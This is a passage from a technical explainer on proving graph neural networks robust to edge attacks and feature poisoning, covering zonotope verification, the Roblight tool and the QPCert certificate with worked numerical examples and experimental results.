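Checking every graph separately takes 2^h runs for h uncertain edges, or about a million for 20 edges. With zonotopes, the computation grows polynomially in h, but the exponent can be high. The number of terms grows at most as h³ for one message-passing step and h⁹ for three, so with three steps, doubling the number of uncertain edges can multiply the number of terms by 512. Merging terms saves time but makes the zonotope larger. In practice, the zonotope method's running time stayed low on a laptop processor, while checking each graph separately quickly became infeasible.

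Ladner and colleagues tested networks with 64 hidden units per node and usually three message-passing steps on two collections of protein graphs and on Cora.

- On the protein graphs, both features and edges were uncertain. Each normalised feature could change by only 0.001, because counterexamples were easy to find for larger changes. The method verified almost all the graphs in one collection, Proteins, but fewer in the other, Enzymes. A possible reason is that the smaller Enzymes graphs have nodes of lower degree, where the approximation of 1/√d is worse.
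- On Cora, only the edges were uncertain, since small changes to binary features have no natural meaning. The verification rates were high for networks with two and three message-passing steps.

Verifying one node in a network with three message-passing steps requires only the nodes within four hops of it, with the extra hop needed to account for the degrees. On Cora, this was still about half the graph on average.

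The uncertain edges in these experiments all came from the original graph, and enough edges stayed fixed to keep each graph connected. The proofs therefore cover deleted or weakened edges but not new ones, although gradient attacks tend to add edges more than delete them. The method can handle possible new edges, but each one adds another uncertain weight, and Cora has millions of unconnected node pairs.

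Robustness to attacks on whole edges can in principle be verified exactly, but the computation is hard. Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025), in *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*, show that deciding whether a successful edge attack exists is NP-complete, even for a fixed network. They say current verification is limited to very small networks, such as those with three layers. Their tool, Roblight, first runs a quick check that can prove safety, find an attack or return "unknown". If the result is unknown, it picks an uncertain edge and checks the graph with and without it. On the path with edge 1–2 uncertain, this split is enough to find the successful attack, which deletes that edge. In the worst case, the number of splits still grows exponentially.

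### Proofs against poisoned features

Robustness to poisoning is harder to verify because the proof has to cover every network the owner might train on the altered data. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) introduced QPCert, the first such certificate for changes to a graph's node features. The attacker may change the features of certain nodes, each by at most δ in a chosen norm, before the owner trains the network. The attacker's choice of changes and the owner's training form a bilevel problem, which QPCert turns into one that standard software can solve.

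**Replacing the network.** As a network's hidden layers get wider, training it becomes equivalent to fitting a support vector machine (SVM), provided the owner uses a particular loss and scaling of the weights. An SVM classifies a node by comparing it with the labelled nodes. With labels y_i of +1 or −1, the score of test node t is

Σ y_i α_i Q_ti.

Q_ti is the similarity between nodes t and i, and α_i, which lies between 0 and a constant C, is the learned importance of labelled node i. The similarity comes from the neural tangent kernel, which compares how small changes to the network's weights affect its outputs at the two nodes. The kernel includes the graph convolution, so poisoning one node can also change similarities between other nodes.

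**Replacing the training.** The best α's satisfy a set of optimality conditions, which put each labelled node in one of three states:

- its margin is at least 1, and α_i = 0
- its margin is exactly 1, and α_i is between 0 and C
- its margin is at most 1, and α_i = C.

QPCert adds these conditions as constraints to the attacker's problem, which reduces two nested optimisation problems to one. Binary variables record each node's state.

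**Bounding the attack.** The attacker affects the result only through the similarities Q_ij. QPCert calculates the lowest and highest value each Q_ij could have, and lets every product α_j Q_ij vary between the corresponding limits. This makes all the constraints linear, and since some variables are binary, the problem becomes a mixed-integer linear program. For a node with a positive score, the solver looks for the lowest possible score. If it is above 0, no allowed poisoning can change the prediction.

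A small example with C = 0.1 shows the last step. The test node has a similarity of 0.8 to a positive labelled node and 0.5 to a negative one. If all similarities between labelled nodes are at most 1, both margins stay below 1, so both α's equal 0.1. The score is 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.03. If the attacker can change each similarity to the test node by up to 0.1, the lowest possible score is 0.1 × (0.7 − 0.6) = 0.01, which proves the node safe. With changes of up to 0.2, the bound is −0.01 and the proof fails. The node might still be safe, because there may be no set of features that produces both changes at once.

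Small feature changes can greatly alter the similarities. If two unit-length embeddings have 384 entries each, changing every entry by up to 0.01 can change their inner product by as much as 0.43.

### Results and limits of QPCert

The program has (m + 1)² + 5m variables for m labelled nodes, and 2m of them are binary. The two-class experiments on real graphs used 20 labelled nodes, which gave 541 variables, 40 of them binary. A two-class problem with 140 labelled nodes, as in the usual Cora set-up, would have 20,581 variables, 280 of them binary, so the method suits tasks with few labels.

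Gosch and colleagues tested QPCert on text embeddings from Cora-ML, on a network of Wikipedia pages, and on artificial graphs. They measured certified accuracy, the share of nodes that the model classifies correctly and that the certificate proves safe. QPCert certified some predictions even when the attacker could change every labelled node, whereas a certificate that allowed unlimited changes would have certified none. All the GNNs had higher certified accuracy than an MLP, which ignores the edges.

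When the attacker could poison only unlabelled nodes, the MLP was immune, because it never uses them in training. Most GNNs still had higher certified accuracy than the MLP on Cora-ML and the artificial graphs for δ up to about 0.1, because the graph's benefit to ordinary accuracy outweighed the extra exposure to poisoning.

On the artificial graphs, adding edges raised certified accuracy when δ was below 0.05 and lowered it when δ was larger, possibly because averaging over more neighbours dilutes small changes, while large changes reach more nodes. GIN and GraphSAGE, both in versions that sum neighbours' messages, had the lowest certified accuracy. Differences between types of network are harder to interpret, though, because the certificate may be tighter for some than for others.

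All these results are for the SVM, which corresponds to an infinitely wide network. If a finite network's narrowest layer has h units, its score differs from the SVM's by an amount of order ln h/√h, with a probability that approaches 1 as h grows. This expression is 0.69 for the 16 hidden units of a typical GCN, 0.22 for 1,000 units and 0.014 for a million. It omits a constant factor, so these values show only how slowly the difference shrinks. To certify a finite network, the lowest SVM score must exceed that difference, not just 0. QPCert therefore gives no useful guarantee for an ordinary GCN with 16 hidden units, especially one trained with cross-entropy.

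### Proven and attacked robustness

On the three-node path, the largest budget proven safe and the size of the smallest successful attack are both 0.122, but the two can differ even for a tiny network with ReLUs. The earlier one-node network had a feature x of 0.05 and a score of 0.2 − 0.5·ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(−x).

| Method | Budget |
|---|---|
| interval arithmetic proves safety up to | 0.11 |
| the prediction really flips just above | 0.15 |
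| PGD from the original point succeeds just above | 0.35 |

The proof's bound is loose because it adds the worst effects of both ReLUs, although x can't be both positive and negative. PGD makes the larger error here because it moves x in the wrong direction. A large gap between proof and attack can therefore come from a weak attack, even if the proof is fairly tight.

Gosch and colleagues made this comparison for poisoning, using the same perturbation set for the proof and the attack. Their attack, a version of PGD with automatic step sizes, takes gradients through the SVM's training. The proven and attacked results were close for small budgets, but the gap widened as δ grew. They attribute the gap to the separate limits on each similarity. These limits are exact for some linear networks, but the attacker usually can't reach all of them at once. A stronger attack might also close part of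 the gap, since gradient ascent through training can get stuck too.
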